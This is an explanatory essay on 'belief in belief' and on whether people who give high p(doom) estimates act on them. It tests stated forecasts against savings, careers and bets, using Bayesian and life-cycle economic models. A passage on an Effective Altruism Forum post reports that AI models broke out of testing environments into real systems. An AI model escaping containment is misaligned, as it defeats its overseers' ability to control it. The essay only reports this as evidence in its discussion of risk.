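# Belief in belief, and whether people who predict AI catastrophe act on the prediction

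## What "belief in belief" means

In September 2026, the public began to ask whether the people who say that artificial intelligence could kill everyone believe it, a question that had mostly occupied specialists until then. A person can sincerely profess a claim without expecting it to come true, and philosophers had described this possibility before anyone applied it to AI. Many listeners instead assumed that the speakers were either forecasting in earnest or selling something.

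Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that two colleagues still at the company publicly endorsed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Anthropic is one of the *frontier laboratories*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are two others. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) attributed the public shock to researchers' estimates of the risk. Researchers routinely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more, and almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

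So people looked for other explanations of the predictions. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that sceptics saw them as part of a push by AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful. Sean Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists other theories he came across: a campaign for regulation, self-promotion, and a way to lift share prices. Some people also thought that anyone who really believed such a prediction would do more than post about it on social media.

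Goedecke concludes that the warnings are sincere, and Scott Alexander (2026) agrees in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander points out that experts with no company to promote are as worried as those who have one. He adds that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the danger of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2013, before he worked in technology. This is good evidence against a marketing plot, but weaker evidence about what anyone expects, because a conviction that someone has repeated since 2013 may shape what they plan for or only what they say.

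The same doubt applies to the heads of AI laboratories. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) asked why chief executives keep warning of catastrophe while releasing stronger models, and advised readers to ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk. LessWrong is a forum of the rationalist community, people who study how to reason better, many of whom have feared advanced AI for years.

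To make either accusation, a critic has to describe someone who isn't lying but doesn't expect what they say to turn out true. Rationalist writers call one such state "belief in belief" and usually explain it with a story about a dragon.

### The dragon in the garage

In *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor looks in and sees only a ladder, paint cans and a tricycle. Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor offers to put flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but Sagan says the dragon floats. He adds that its fire gives off no heat for an infrared sensor to detect, and that it has no body for spray paint to stick to. Sagan then asks what the difference is between a dragon like that and no dragon.

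His moral concerns hypotheses. If no conceivable observation could count against a claim, the claim is worthless as a statement of fact, however inspiring it may be. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. For any test result E:

odds on the dragon after E = odds before E × P(E | dragon) / P(E | no dragon)

Every excuse makes the two probabilities on the right equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The claim can then be neither refuted nor confirmed. Invisibility alone would not make the probabilities equal. Sagan also imagines footprints forming in the flour while the visitor watches and the sensor going off its scale, and he grants that the visitor would then have to admit that something was there.

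The argument predates the dragon story. In "Theology and Falsification" (1950), the British philosopher Antony Flew adapted a tale by John Wisdom about two explorers who find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One of them insists that a gardener tends the plot. They keep watch and see nobody. They put up an electrified fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but nobody cries out and the dogs never bark. The believer then says the gardener is invisible and intangible, has no scent and does not feel electric shocks. Flew was criticizing talk about God. He thought that a statement compatible with anything that might happen no longer asserted anything.

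Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* (2007) retells the dragon story for a different purpose. (Yudkowsky is also one of the earliest and most pessimistic of those who warn about AI, and people now apply the essay's test to him.) In his version, the visitor suggests listening for heavy breathing, and the claimant quickly replies that the dragon is inaudible. The visitor suggests measuring the carbon dioxide in the air, and the claimant says the dragon does not breathe. When the visitor proposes throwing a bag of flour into the air to outline the dragon's body, the claimant says the dragon is permeable to flour.

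Yudkowsky focuses on the timing of the excuses. The claimant produces each one before anyone has run the test, so they must already know that the tests will find silence, ordinary air and flour all over the floor. Somewhere in their mind, they must have an accurate model of a garage without a dragon. Sagan asked whether the dragon hypothesis means anything, while Yudkowsky asks what the person making the claim expects to see.

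This gives an *advance-excuse test* for beliefs, which is to propose a new observation and see whether the person becomes curious about the result or starts explaining why it will show nothing. Someone who expected a dragon would welcome the carbon dioxide meter, because the reading might convince the neighbours.

The test can mislead. An astronomer who predicts that no telescope will show dark matter shining is not making excuses, because her theory has always been that dark matter gives off no light. But she can also predict where its gravity should bend the light of distant galaxies, while the dragon's owner can offer no similar prediction. People may also produce quick excuses just because they are practiced in arguing, without having a model of the garage. The sign is strongest when the excuses cover many unrelated tests and the claimant can't suggest a test of their own when invited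 to.

### Dennett's phrase and Yudkowsky's revision

Yudkowsky took "belief in belief" from *Breaking the Spell*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 2006 book about religion as a natural phenomenon. As Yudkowsky reports it, Dennett observed that when something is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one *ought* to believe it. A child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus may feel that good children believe in him, and push the doubts away. Yudkowsky adds an invented doctrine, that the "Ultimate Cosmic Sky" is both perfectly blue and perfectly green. One can easily believe that accepting this doctrine is virtuous, even though it is hard to say what believing it would mean.

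People who have belief in belief can rarely report it. They think believing is a virtue, so saying "I don't believe it, but I think I should" would be admitting that they lack the virtue. Instead they believe that they believe. If asked whether they mean it, they will say yes without lying. Asking people who warn of AI catastrophe whether they are serious therefore can't settle whether they believe it.

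Yudkowsky disagrees with Dennett about how much of this happens in words. He finds it unrealistic that the dragon's owner has in mind the proposition "it is beneficial to believe that there is a dragon in my garage". He therefore argues that belief has to include the unspoken expectations that control what a person anticipates. For example, you can open your garage door expecting no dragon without ever thinking the sentence "there is no dragon in my garage". Belief in belief also has to include wordless habits, such as flinching from the thought of admitting a doubt. The owner may flinch for fear of ridicule, or because they like to think of themselves as the dragon's discoverer.

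On this account, the question "does the owner really believe in the dragon?" has no single answer, because "believe" covers two states that can differ. A person's *stated belief* is what they say, aloud or to themselves, that they hold true. Their *anticipation* is what they expect to experience, and it shows in what surprises them and what they prepare for. Belief in belief is the conviction that one believes a claim, or ought to, and a person can have it without expecting to experience what the claim implies.

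A loan shows how these can differ. A woman lends her brother 500 dollars, which he promises to return in March. Whether he will return it is a fact about him that her opinion does not change. Her budget shows whether she *expects* the money, since she will have counted it towards the March rent if she does. She *says* that he will repay her, and she thinks it *right* to believe him because a loyal sister trusts her brother. But suppose she has planned March without the 500 dollars and already has an excuse ready for him, that he has had a hard winter. Then she believes in believing him but does not expect to be paid, though he may still repay her.

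She might also expect the money *and* think that she ought to expect it. Yudkowsky considers this combination far less of a problem, because a person who holds both will make a prediction that could prove wrong, and may even give up the belief if it does. He adds in a note that belief in belief can still interfere when the person isn't completely confident in the belief itself. The combination matters for AI because many of those who warn about it move in circles where taking the risk seriously earns respect. Some critics even read a person's estimate of the risk as a sign of membership. They may be right, but a person can signal membership with an estimate and also believe it.

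People can also understate what they anticipate. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible and express more fear elsewhere. If so, they anticipate worse than they say publicly, and a critic who compares their conduct with their interviews is using the wrong statement of their beliefs.

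At least one person has given a first-hand account of stating a belief about AI without the matching anticipation. The account is *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good), and its writer works for an AI safety organisation. The writer used to put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5% and 15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way", while not actually believing that there was "much chance any of the really crazy stuff happens". The idea that a model might copy itself out of the building during a laboratory evaluation seemed ridiculous to the writer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced something close to this when they said, as Fortune recounted, that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems. The writer has since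 stopped dismissing the more extreme fears. This is one person's memory of an earlier state of mind, and people who change their minds tend to remember themselves as more naive than they were. Still, the writer dismissed the extreme scenarios while giving that estimate, and the dismissal was the better guide to what the writer expected.

None of this settles whether the claim itself is true. If everyone who warned about AI did so only out of vanity, loyalty or fear of ridicule, AI systems would be as dangerous, or as harmless, as they are now. Sincerity does not establish the claim either. Goedecke vouches for the sincerity of the people he describes, but he leans towards finding the scenario "too silly to credit". Sincerity does matter to readers who cannot judge the technical arguments and so rely on the word of experts. They have reason to discount that word if it does not reflect what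 the experts expect.

### p(doom), and what can replace a look in the garage

People who warn about AI often state their belief as *p(doom)*, the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating this probability, and that "doom" can include the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner (2025) collected in *The Economics of p(doom)* range from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky).

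A p(doom) means little without a specified event and date. Christiano gave about 50% for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future, by whatever route, within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% for extinction. Axios quotes Hinton at 10% to 20%, while Growiec and Prettner's list has him at 50%. Hinton has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he ends up at 10% to 20% after allowing for the opinions of colleagues who worry less. It is unclear which of the two should guide his conduct. Amodei gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which specifies neither an event nor a date. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic and one of the two colleagues who backed Coxon, gave more than 10% for the death of all humans within the next decade. That is specific enough to hold him to, although The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI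 labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) cautions that a personal probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement.

Surveys show that high estimates, meaning about 10% or more, are common among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Alexander reports that in the 2024 round, more than half of the 1,580 researchers surveyed said at least 10%.

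In the 2022 round, according to Nolan, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI advances in general, and 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that contains it, so it seems that at least some of these researchers chose a figure to suit the wording and had no settled expectation.

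*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises Sagan's complaint against the case made by Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. The complaint is only partly fair, because their case has some implications that people can check before a catastrophe. For example, a model breaking out of its test environment is something like a print in the flour. It supports the claim that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes, but doesn't show whether such behaviour would kill anyone, let alone everyone.

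The prediction of AI catastrophe is harder to check than the dragon, which anyone can look for by opening the garage door. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to record that the forecast was right. If the date passes quietly, a person who said 10% is not refuted, since they thought a quiet outcome was 90% likely. So critics who want to know what such a person anticipates look at conduct, such as whether the person pays into a pension, takes bets, has children or stays in their job. The sister's budget in February would be similar evidence, and it is easy to interpret because everyone knows what a person who expects 500 dollars in March would do with it. It is much less obvious what a person who sees a 10% chance of everyone's death within ten years should do differently now.

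## The argument from behaviour, and how to state the belief so that it can be tested

Most critics who look at conduct point to what people have not done. *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity*, a blog post from March 2026, complains that some forecasters expect AI to kill everyone or make humans obsolete within a few years, yet "none of the AI End-Time Doomers have actually changed their lives". The post makes the same argument about religion. Its writer has had moments of ecstasy, and says that anyone who truly expected to feel like that all the time after death would look forward to dying. Western believers do not live as if they expected this, so the writer doubts that they believe it.

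This inference from a missing action to a missing belief is the *argument from behaviour*. In full, it runs:

1. S says that a catastrophe has probability p of happening by date T.
2. Anyone who believed this would do B.
3. S does not do B.
4. Therefore S does not believe it.

If the premises are true, S does not anticipate the catastrophe with anything like probability p. This does not imply that S is lying.

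Premise 3 of the blog post, that nobody with a high estimate has changed their life, is false, as two cases show. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) recounts that Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety. These cases don't show that a person who predicts catastrophe and then lives as before believes the prediction.

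### A professor who gave 99%

The psychologist Paul Bloom may have met such a person. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* quotes his account. At a festival, a computer science professor told the audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. He was very funny about it, and explained how an AI could use bitcoin to bribe people online into creating a supervirus. Bloom later asked him whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom grants that it was none of his business, but he would bet that the professor did not want to admit that his views had "no effect at all on how he lived his life".

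It is hard to think of a better case for the argument. At 99%, money that the professor saves for after the ten years has about one chance in a hundred of doing anyone any good. He could stop saving without courage or allies, and he would have more to spend even though stopping has no influence on AI. The usual reasons for doing nothing about a danger, that action is difficult or pointless, don't apply.

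One reply on the same LessWrong page defends people who save anyway, arguing that if there is a 95% chance that the universe disappears overnight, you should plan for the 5% chance that it doesn't, when you will want the savings. This works for an overnight end because there is little time to enjoy the money first, but the professor had ten years. With a 99% chance of catastrophe, saving would be the better choice only if a dollar would do him about a hundred times as much good in old age as it would now.

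But Bloom never found out whether the professor saves, so premise 3 is a guess in his story. People have other reasons for not discussing their finances with someone they have just met at a festival. If someone filled in that fact, the anecdote would show what a strong case looks like.

### What would a believer do?

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim that anyone who believed the prediction would do B. Critics rarely defend this premise, perhaps because each of them fills in B with what seems natural to them and doesn't notice that it needs defending. Bloom thinks of savings, the economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan think of bets, and some critics say that a believer would turn to violence. A reader commenting on Ozy's *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* asked whether the people Ozy had interviewed truly believed their forecasts, given how they lived. The reader would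 expect to become more "creative/risky/wild" if the world were ending, and did not find the interviewees' life changes very surprising.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asked whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. His test concerns duty rather than savings, so someone who worked full-time on AI safety while paying into a pension would pass it but fail Bloom's.

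Gowers also admits that part of him had resisted studying the question because he feared the responsibilities he might find. He had similarly avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, and carried on eating meat with only slight discomfort. This matters for the choice of B, because people often fail to do what they suspect or even know to be right, so a neglected duty is weak evidence that someone lacks the belief behind it. People neglect their own comfort less often, so a question about money, like Bloom's, is a better test than a question about sacrifice.

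Premise 2 also depends on whether B would help. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a small but real risk like that of nuclear war, which people have lived under for decades, clearly shouldn't radically change what you do unless your actions affect the risk, either for yourself or for the world. In that case, the decision depends on the *marginal effect*, the difference that one person's choice makes to the probability of catastrophe.

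Knowing how much a believer could reduce the risk is not enough to predict what they would do. Gowers explains the reasoning behind Tsimerman's move as follows. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The same reduction would lower each mathematician's own chance of dying by one in a thousand, and any single recruit would contribute only a small part of it. An altruist might therefore change careers while a more self-interested colleague with the same p(doom) did not, and neither choice would show disbelief.

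What people do also depends on their options. Another commenter on Ozy's post writes that they can't just work on what they care about, because they don't know how things will turn out and still have to find a job that pays. *You can't really bet on doom* adds that different catastrophes call for contradictory plans. If AI gradually takes power away from people while the economy booms, it may be best to save now and spend during the boom. A gradual decline would call for a different plan. A person who takes both possibilities seriously may reasonably follow neither plan.

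Some people try to avoid all this with a threshold. *Varieties of doom* reports a convention that a p(doom) above 10% makes you a "doomer", on the view that a probability that high is more than enough to settle what you should do about AI. Its author, who has sometimes given 12% in private, disagrees with good reason, since someone can put the risk at 12% without knowing whether they can reduce it, or how.

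A more defensible premise 2 would be that someone with S's values and options would *probably* do B if they gave that probability to that event by that date and thought B was worth doing in the circumstances. The argument would no longer be a proof, but a critic could see from the premise what to find out.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition

The critic must first establish what S believes. Reports of Evan Hubinger's September 2026 statement show how easily this gets lost. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, and Axios both keep his prediction as the death of all humans within a decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) adds the word "could", which, taken literally, makes the estimate about what AI will be able to do. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s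 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger considered current risks low, and the 10% was for a future "without proper safeguards". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made the deadline about six years earlier. That date may have come from Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

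A condition such as "without proper safeguards" can change the belief a great deal. The overall probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | safeguards) × P(safeguards) + P(catastrophe | no safeguards) × P(no safeguards)

Suppose someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% in a future without safeguards and almost zero in a future with them, and thinks the two futures equally likely. (These figures are invented.) The overall probability is then about 5%. An obvious way for this person to act on the belief is to work on safeguards, as Hubinger does for a living.

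Soares's estimate is higher and, in context, fairly precise. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked him on a podcast whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, it would almost certainly end human life. If Soares is nearly certain of that, most of his doubt about the ten-year figure must be about whether anyone will build one by then. That fits his remark to Thompson that the outcome is not inevitable, and it gives him a reason to campaign against building one.

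Dario Amodei gives a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", but a critic can't infer much from that about how he should act, because things could go that badly and people could still need their pensions. Axios reports Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction, while TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports it as the chance that AI "could seize control". People might survive a loss of control, so someone who gave 10% to 20% for that could consistently give a lower chance of extinction.

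People often mistake Paul Christiano's 20% for an extinction estimate too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes his wording from 2023, which was that *most* humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. This could leave a great many survivors, and nobody yet knows when the ten years will begin. On the same page, Jan Leike of Anthropic accepts a range of more than 10% and less than 90% as his own. That may be an honest answer, but almost any way of life would be consistent with some number in that range.

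Sometimes a prediction has no date. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a prominent sceptic, notes that Scott Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three without giving dates. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) instead uses 2027, "about six weeks from now", which was the most likely year in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. But in the passage Pinker quotes from it, the AI kills people in mid-2030. So 2027 can't be the forecast's date for extinction, and a critic who expected Alexander to give away his possessions in December 2026 would be testing a belief he has not stated.

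A critic should also ask where a number came from. Hinton's 10% to 20%, for example, already allows for the views of less worried colleagues. In The Point's *Dispatches from the present*, the writer's friend, who is considering not saving for retirement, bases his figure of 10% on conversations with AI researchers and on what he knows about the laboratories, so it partly reflects the researchers' opinions. A person deciding what to do should use everything they know, including what other people think, so the argument from behaviour should test Hinton's adjusted figure rather than his unadjusted impression.

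Gold objects to all such numbers because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one, but a listener who hears "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. This is a good reason not to adopt Hubinger's number. The objection matters less for finding out what Hubinger expects, because people often act on badly founded expectations. But if 10% is only shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios says it can be inside a laboratory, Hubinger might as easily have said 5% or 20%, so a fair critic would demand only conduct that makes sense across that whole range.

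Estimates vary widely among researchers generally. The podcaster Lex Fridman said in 2024 that most AI engineers he speaks with give between 1% and 20%, according to Business Insider. The same article says that a study of 2,700 AI researchers "indicated there's only a 5% chance" of extinction. It was probably describing the median answer to a question in the 2023 survey that also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. The argument from behaviour has little force against researchers at that median, because believing there is a 5% chance of something terrible at some point implies almost nothing about what they should do this year.

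### From a probability to a yearly risk

To compare estimates with different deadlines, it helps to convert them to an *annual hazard*, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is a constant h, the probability of getting through T years is e^(−hT). Someone who gives probability p to catastrophe by then thinks that this equals 1 − p. Solving for h gives

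h = −ln(1 − p) / T

For 10% in ten years, this is 0.105/10, or about 1.05% a year. For 50% in ten years, it is 0.693/10, or about 6.9%. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate. The chance of catastrophe within any single year is 1 − e^(−h), which makes 6.9% into 6.7% and hardly changes the smaller figure.)

| Who | Probability | Event | Deadline | Hazard, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's professor | 99% | extinction | about ten years | 46% a year |
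| Soares | over 50% | humans no longer around | ten years | over 6.9% a year |
| Hubinger | over 10% | death of all humans | ten years | over 1.05% a year |
| Christiano (2023) | 20% | most humans die | ten years after powerful AI | 2.2% a year from then |
| Alexander | 20–33% | extinction | none | unknown |
| Hinton | 10–20% | extinction, or AI seizing control | none | unknown |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | unknown |

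The conversion can show that forecasts agree even when their percentages look very different. Business Insider reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a 99.9% chance of extinction within the next hundred years. That is the same hazard, 6.9% a year, as an even chance of extinction within ten years, because the chance of surviving ten such decades in a row is about one in a thousand. The 30% in five years that Gowers imagined comes to 7.1% a year.

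A careless date can also greatly change the annual risk that a prediction implies. Ten per cent by the end of 2030, counted from September 2026, is about 2.5% a year, more than twice the hazard in Hubinger's own statement. Alexander's lower figure of one in five would mean 2.2% a year if he meant over ten years, and a tenth of that if he meant over a hundred.

An annual risk of 1% is roughly the death rate of Americans in their early sixties, and 7% is roughly that of Americans in their early eighties. We don't take a sixty-two-year-old's long-term plans as evidence that she disbelieves the mortality tables. The comparison leaves out the worst part of extinction, that everyone else dies too, but it gives a sense of scale for private decisions such as saving.

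Over longer periods, the chance of survival depends on what happens to the risk after the deadline. If the risk stays constant for thirty years, someone who gives 10% per decade should expect a 73% chance of surviving (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and someone who gives 50% per decade should expect 12.5%. If the danger passes after the first decade, the chances are 90% and 50%. Either assumption could be reasonable. Someone who thinks the danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence might expect it to pass once the new systems have proved safe, while someone who expects laboratories to keep building stronger models might not. A thirty-year-old who gives 50% for the next decade could therefore put her chance of reaching sixty at either 50% or 12.5%, and a critic can't tell which from her ten-year estimate alone.

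The yearly risk may also rise over the decade. In Maxwell's report, Hubinger calls current risks low. If the yearly risk starts at zero and climbs steadily, adding up to 10% over ten years, only about 0.1% falls in the first year and about 2% in the last. Someone who believes this would have little reason to live differently today, though they should be watching for signs that the risk is growing.

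### How much an ordinary life shows

Believers will only *probably* do B, so the argument from behaviour works better as a question about evidence than as a deduction. A critic can ask how much more often people who anticipate the catastrophe do B than people who only say they expect it. This is the *likelihood ratio*, P(conduct | anticipates) / P(conduct | does not anticipate). The critic multiplies their starting odds by it, as with the tests for the dragon.

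Suppose that 70% of those who anticipate the catastrophe save for retirement, that 90% of those who only profess to anticipate it do (both figures are invented), and that S is equally likely to be in either group. If S saves, the likelihood ratio is 70/90, and the probability that S anticipates the catastrophe falls from 50% to 44%. If S does not save, the ratio is 30/10, and the probability rises to 75%. Saving is weak evidence because most people in both groups save, whereas not saving is three times as common among those who anticipate the catastrophe.

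These results depend heavily on the 70%, which should itself depend on what the person believes. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance in the next decade has nearly as much reason to save as anyone else, while Bloom's professor has hardly any. The table varies the share of savers among those who anticipate the catastrophe and keeps the share among the others at 90%. All the shares are invented.

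| Savers among those who anticipate it | Probability of anticipation if S saves | If S does not save |
|---|---|---|
| 88% (a belief like Hubinger's) | 49% | 55% |
| 70% | 44% | 75% |
| 20% (a belief like the professor's) | 18% | 89% |

So if Bloom had learned that the professor was paying into a pension, he would have had good evidence for his suspicion, but learning the same about Hubinger would provide almost no evidence.

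A critic might reply that savings aren't the only evidence. If S saves, has a long mortgage and is planning a career for a teenage daughter, multiplying three likelihood ratios of 70/90 lowers a probability of 50% to 32%. But that is correct only if the three facts are independent given what S anticipates, and they usually aren't. A conventional person does all of these things because their neighbours do, and once you know that S is conventional, the mortgage adds little to what you learned from the savings.

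People also give up saving for reasons unconnected with doom. TechSpot infers from Soares's lack of retirement contributions that he expects the worst. But Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite* ("I don't save for my retirement"), points out that Elon Musk also advised people not to worry about retirement, in January 2026, for the opposite reason. Others can't afford to save, or never get round to it. If 20% of those who merely profess the belief have stopped saving, rather than 10%, then seeing that S doesn't save raises the probability that S really believes from 50% to only 60%, instead of 75%. Soares has explained why he stopped, and his explanation, if one trusts it, rules out most of the alternatives.

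A critic wants *diagnostic behaviour*, meaning conduct that is much more likely if a person holds the belief than if they do not. Gowers reports that Tsimerman changed career both because he feared what AI might do and because he did not see much future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoys. A mathematician who thought AI harmless but brilliant at mathematics might also have left the field for the second reason. Tsimerman's choice of AI safety, out of everything a Fields medallist could do next, is therefore better evidence of what he expects than his decision to leave mathematics.

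## Saving for retirement

A professor who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 99% has an obvious reason to stop saving. Most people with high estimates give much lower numbers, and they would have to calculate how much less to save than their neighbours. Economists already have a suitable model, because ordinary savers don't know how long they will live either. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) works out how a person should spread their spending over a life of unknown length.

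### What the life-cycle model predicts

You can only enjoy money in the years when you are alive. So for each future year, Yaari's model multiplies the satisfaction that a person would get from their spending by the probability that they live to see that year. The person then picks the spending plan with the highest total. In a form close to the one that Milevsky (2011) uses in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, the total is

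∫ e^(−ρt) × S(t) × u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is spending at time t, u is the satisfaction it gives, and S(t) is the probability of still being alive. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which the person discounts satisfaction just because it comes later. If the only danger is extinction at a constant annual hazard h, then S(t) = e^(−ht), and the first two factors combine into e^(−(ρ+h)t).

The answer also depends on r, the interest rate after inflation, and on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. An additional dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who already spends c. With γ = 2, a person who spends twice as much gets a quarter as much good out of one more dollar. Under the best plan, the person can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. The value of a dollar, with the interest it has earned by then, must therefore be the same in every year:

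e^(rt) × e^(−(ρ+h)t) × c(t)^(−γ) = constant

Taking logarithms and solving for the growth rate of c gives

growth of desired spending = (r − ρ − h) / γ

Suppose that r = 4%, ρ = 1% and γ = 2, which are fairly ordinary values. Without any risk from AI, the person wants their spending to grow by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5% a year. If they put the chance of extinction at 10% per decade, the hazard is 1.05% a year and they want growth of about 1.0%. At 50% per decade, the hazard is 6.9% and they want to spend the most now and cut back by about 2.0% every year.

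The table shows how this affects the share of her pay that a hypothetical thirty-year-old has to save in her first year. Her pay rises by 1.5% a year, and she will retire at 65 and, if AI doesn't kill her, die at 90. The share is high because she has no savings yet and will get no state pension.

| Her estimate | Desired growth while the risk lasts | Saves at thirty if the risk lasts for life | Saves at thirty if it ends after ten years |
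|---|---|---|---|
| no risk | 1.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% per decade | 1.0% | 16% | 22% |
| 50% per decade | −2.0% | nothing (she would like to borrow) | nothing |

If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks the danger will pass within ten years, her saving rate is three percentage points lower. An observer would hardly notice, since people on the same pay often differ by more. Even the nine-point drop in the other column would be hard to attribute to AI without asking her. At 50%, the change is visible, because she spends everything she earns at thirty. If she expects the risk to last for life and can't borrow, she doesn't start saving until about forty-five. If she thinks the danger will end after ten years, she saves more each year during that decade and is saving 29% of her pay at forty.

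The formula adds the hazard to the rate of impatience, ρ. A person with ρ = 1% who puts the chance of extinction at 10% per decade has the same savings plan as a person with ρ = 2.05% who has never heard of AI risk, so a critic who looks only at savings can't tell a belief like Hubinger's from slightly greater impatience. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, which sets out the same model with time divided into separate periods, leaves out impatience, so the chance of dying is the only reason to prefer money now.

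A risk of extinction should also reduce saving more than an equal risk of dying alone. A mother who fears only for her own life may keep saving for her children, but extinction would leave no heirs. Ordinary savers can also buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. The insurer can pay survivors more because it keeps the money of customers who died early. Yaari showed that a fair annuity raises the return on savings from r to r + h, which cancels the hazard in the formula. No insurer can offer this against extinction, because its customers would either all survive or all die.

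### Planning for the worlds in which one survives

Many people who fear AI still save for retirement. In November 2026, Annapurna asked LessWrong readers *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* and got two replies, both in favour of saving. In one, a user called Ustice argued that even someone who sees an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare to survive, because if they did, they would have decades left to live.

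People who predict AI catastrophe still have a good reason to save something, because the money will be useful if they survive. But this doesn't justify saving the same amount whatever the risk, because they are less likely to use the money as the risk rises. In Yaari's model, savers plan only for the futures in which they survive, because money has no value to them in the others, but they weight those futures by their probability.

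The weighting has a simple result if all of the danger comes before retirement. Let S be the chance of getting through it. The best ratio of spending in retirement to spending now is then S^(1/γ) times what it would be without the danger. With γ = 2, that is the square root of S:

| Chance of catastrophe before retirement | Retirement spending relative to spending now, compared with a saver who sees no danger |
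|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 99% | 10% |

Ustice is right that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% should still provide for old age, but they should plan on less than half the usual retirement spending. Planned spending falls more slowly than the chance of survival, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% should cut their planned spending by less than half. Bloom's professor could use this argument to defend saving a little for the 1% chance that he survives, but not saving as much as his colleagues.

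A short deadline weakens the reply further, because a person who expects to know the answer in two years can put off saving until then. If the hypothetical thirty-year-old spends everything for two years and then saves at the usual rate, she loses only about 8% of her retirement fund, which she can make up by saving slightly more afterwards. If she waits ten years, she loses about 38%. Since waiting ten years costs much more if the prediction is wrong, going a decade without saving is better evidence of what a person expects than skipping a year or two.

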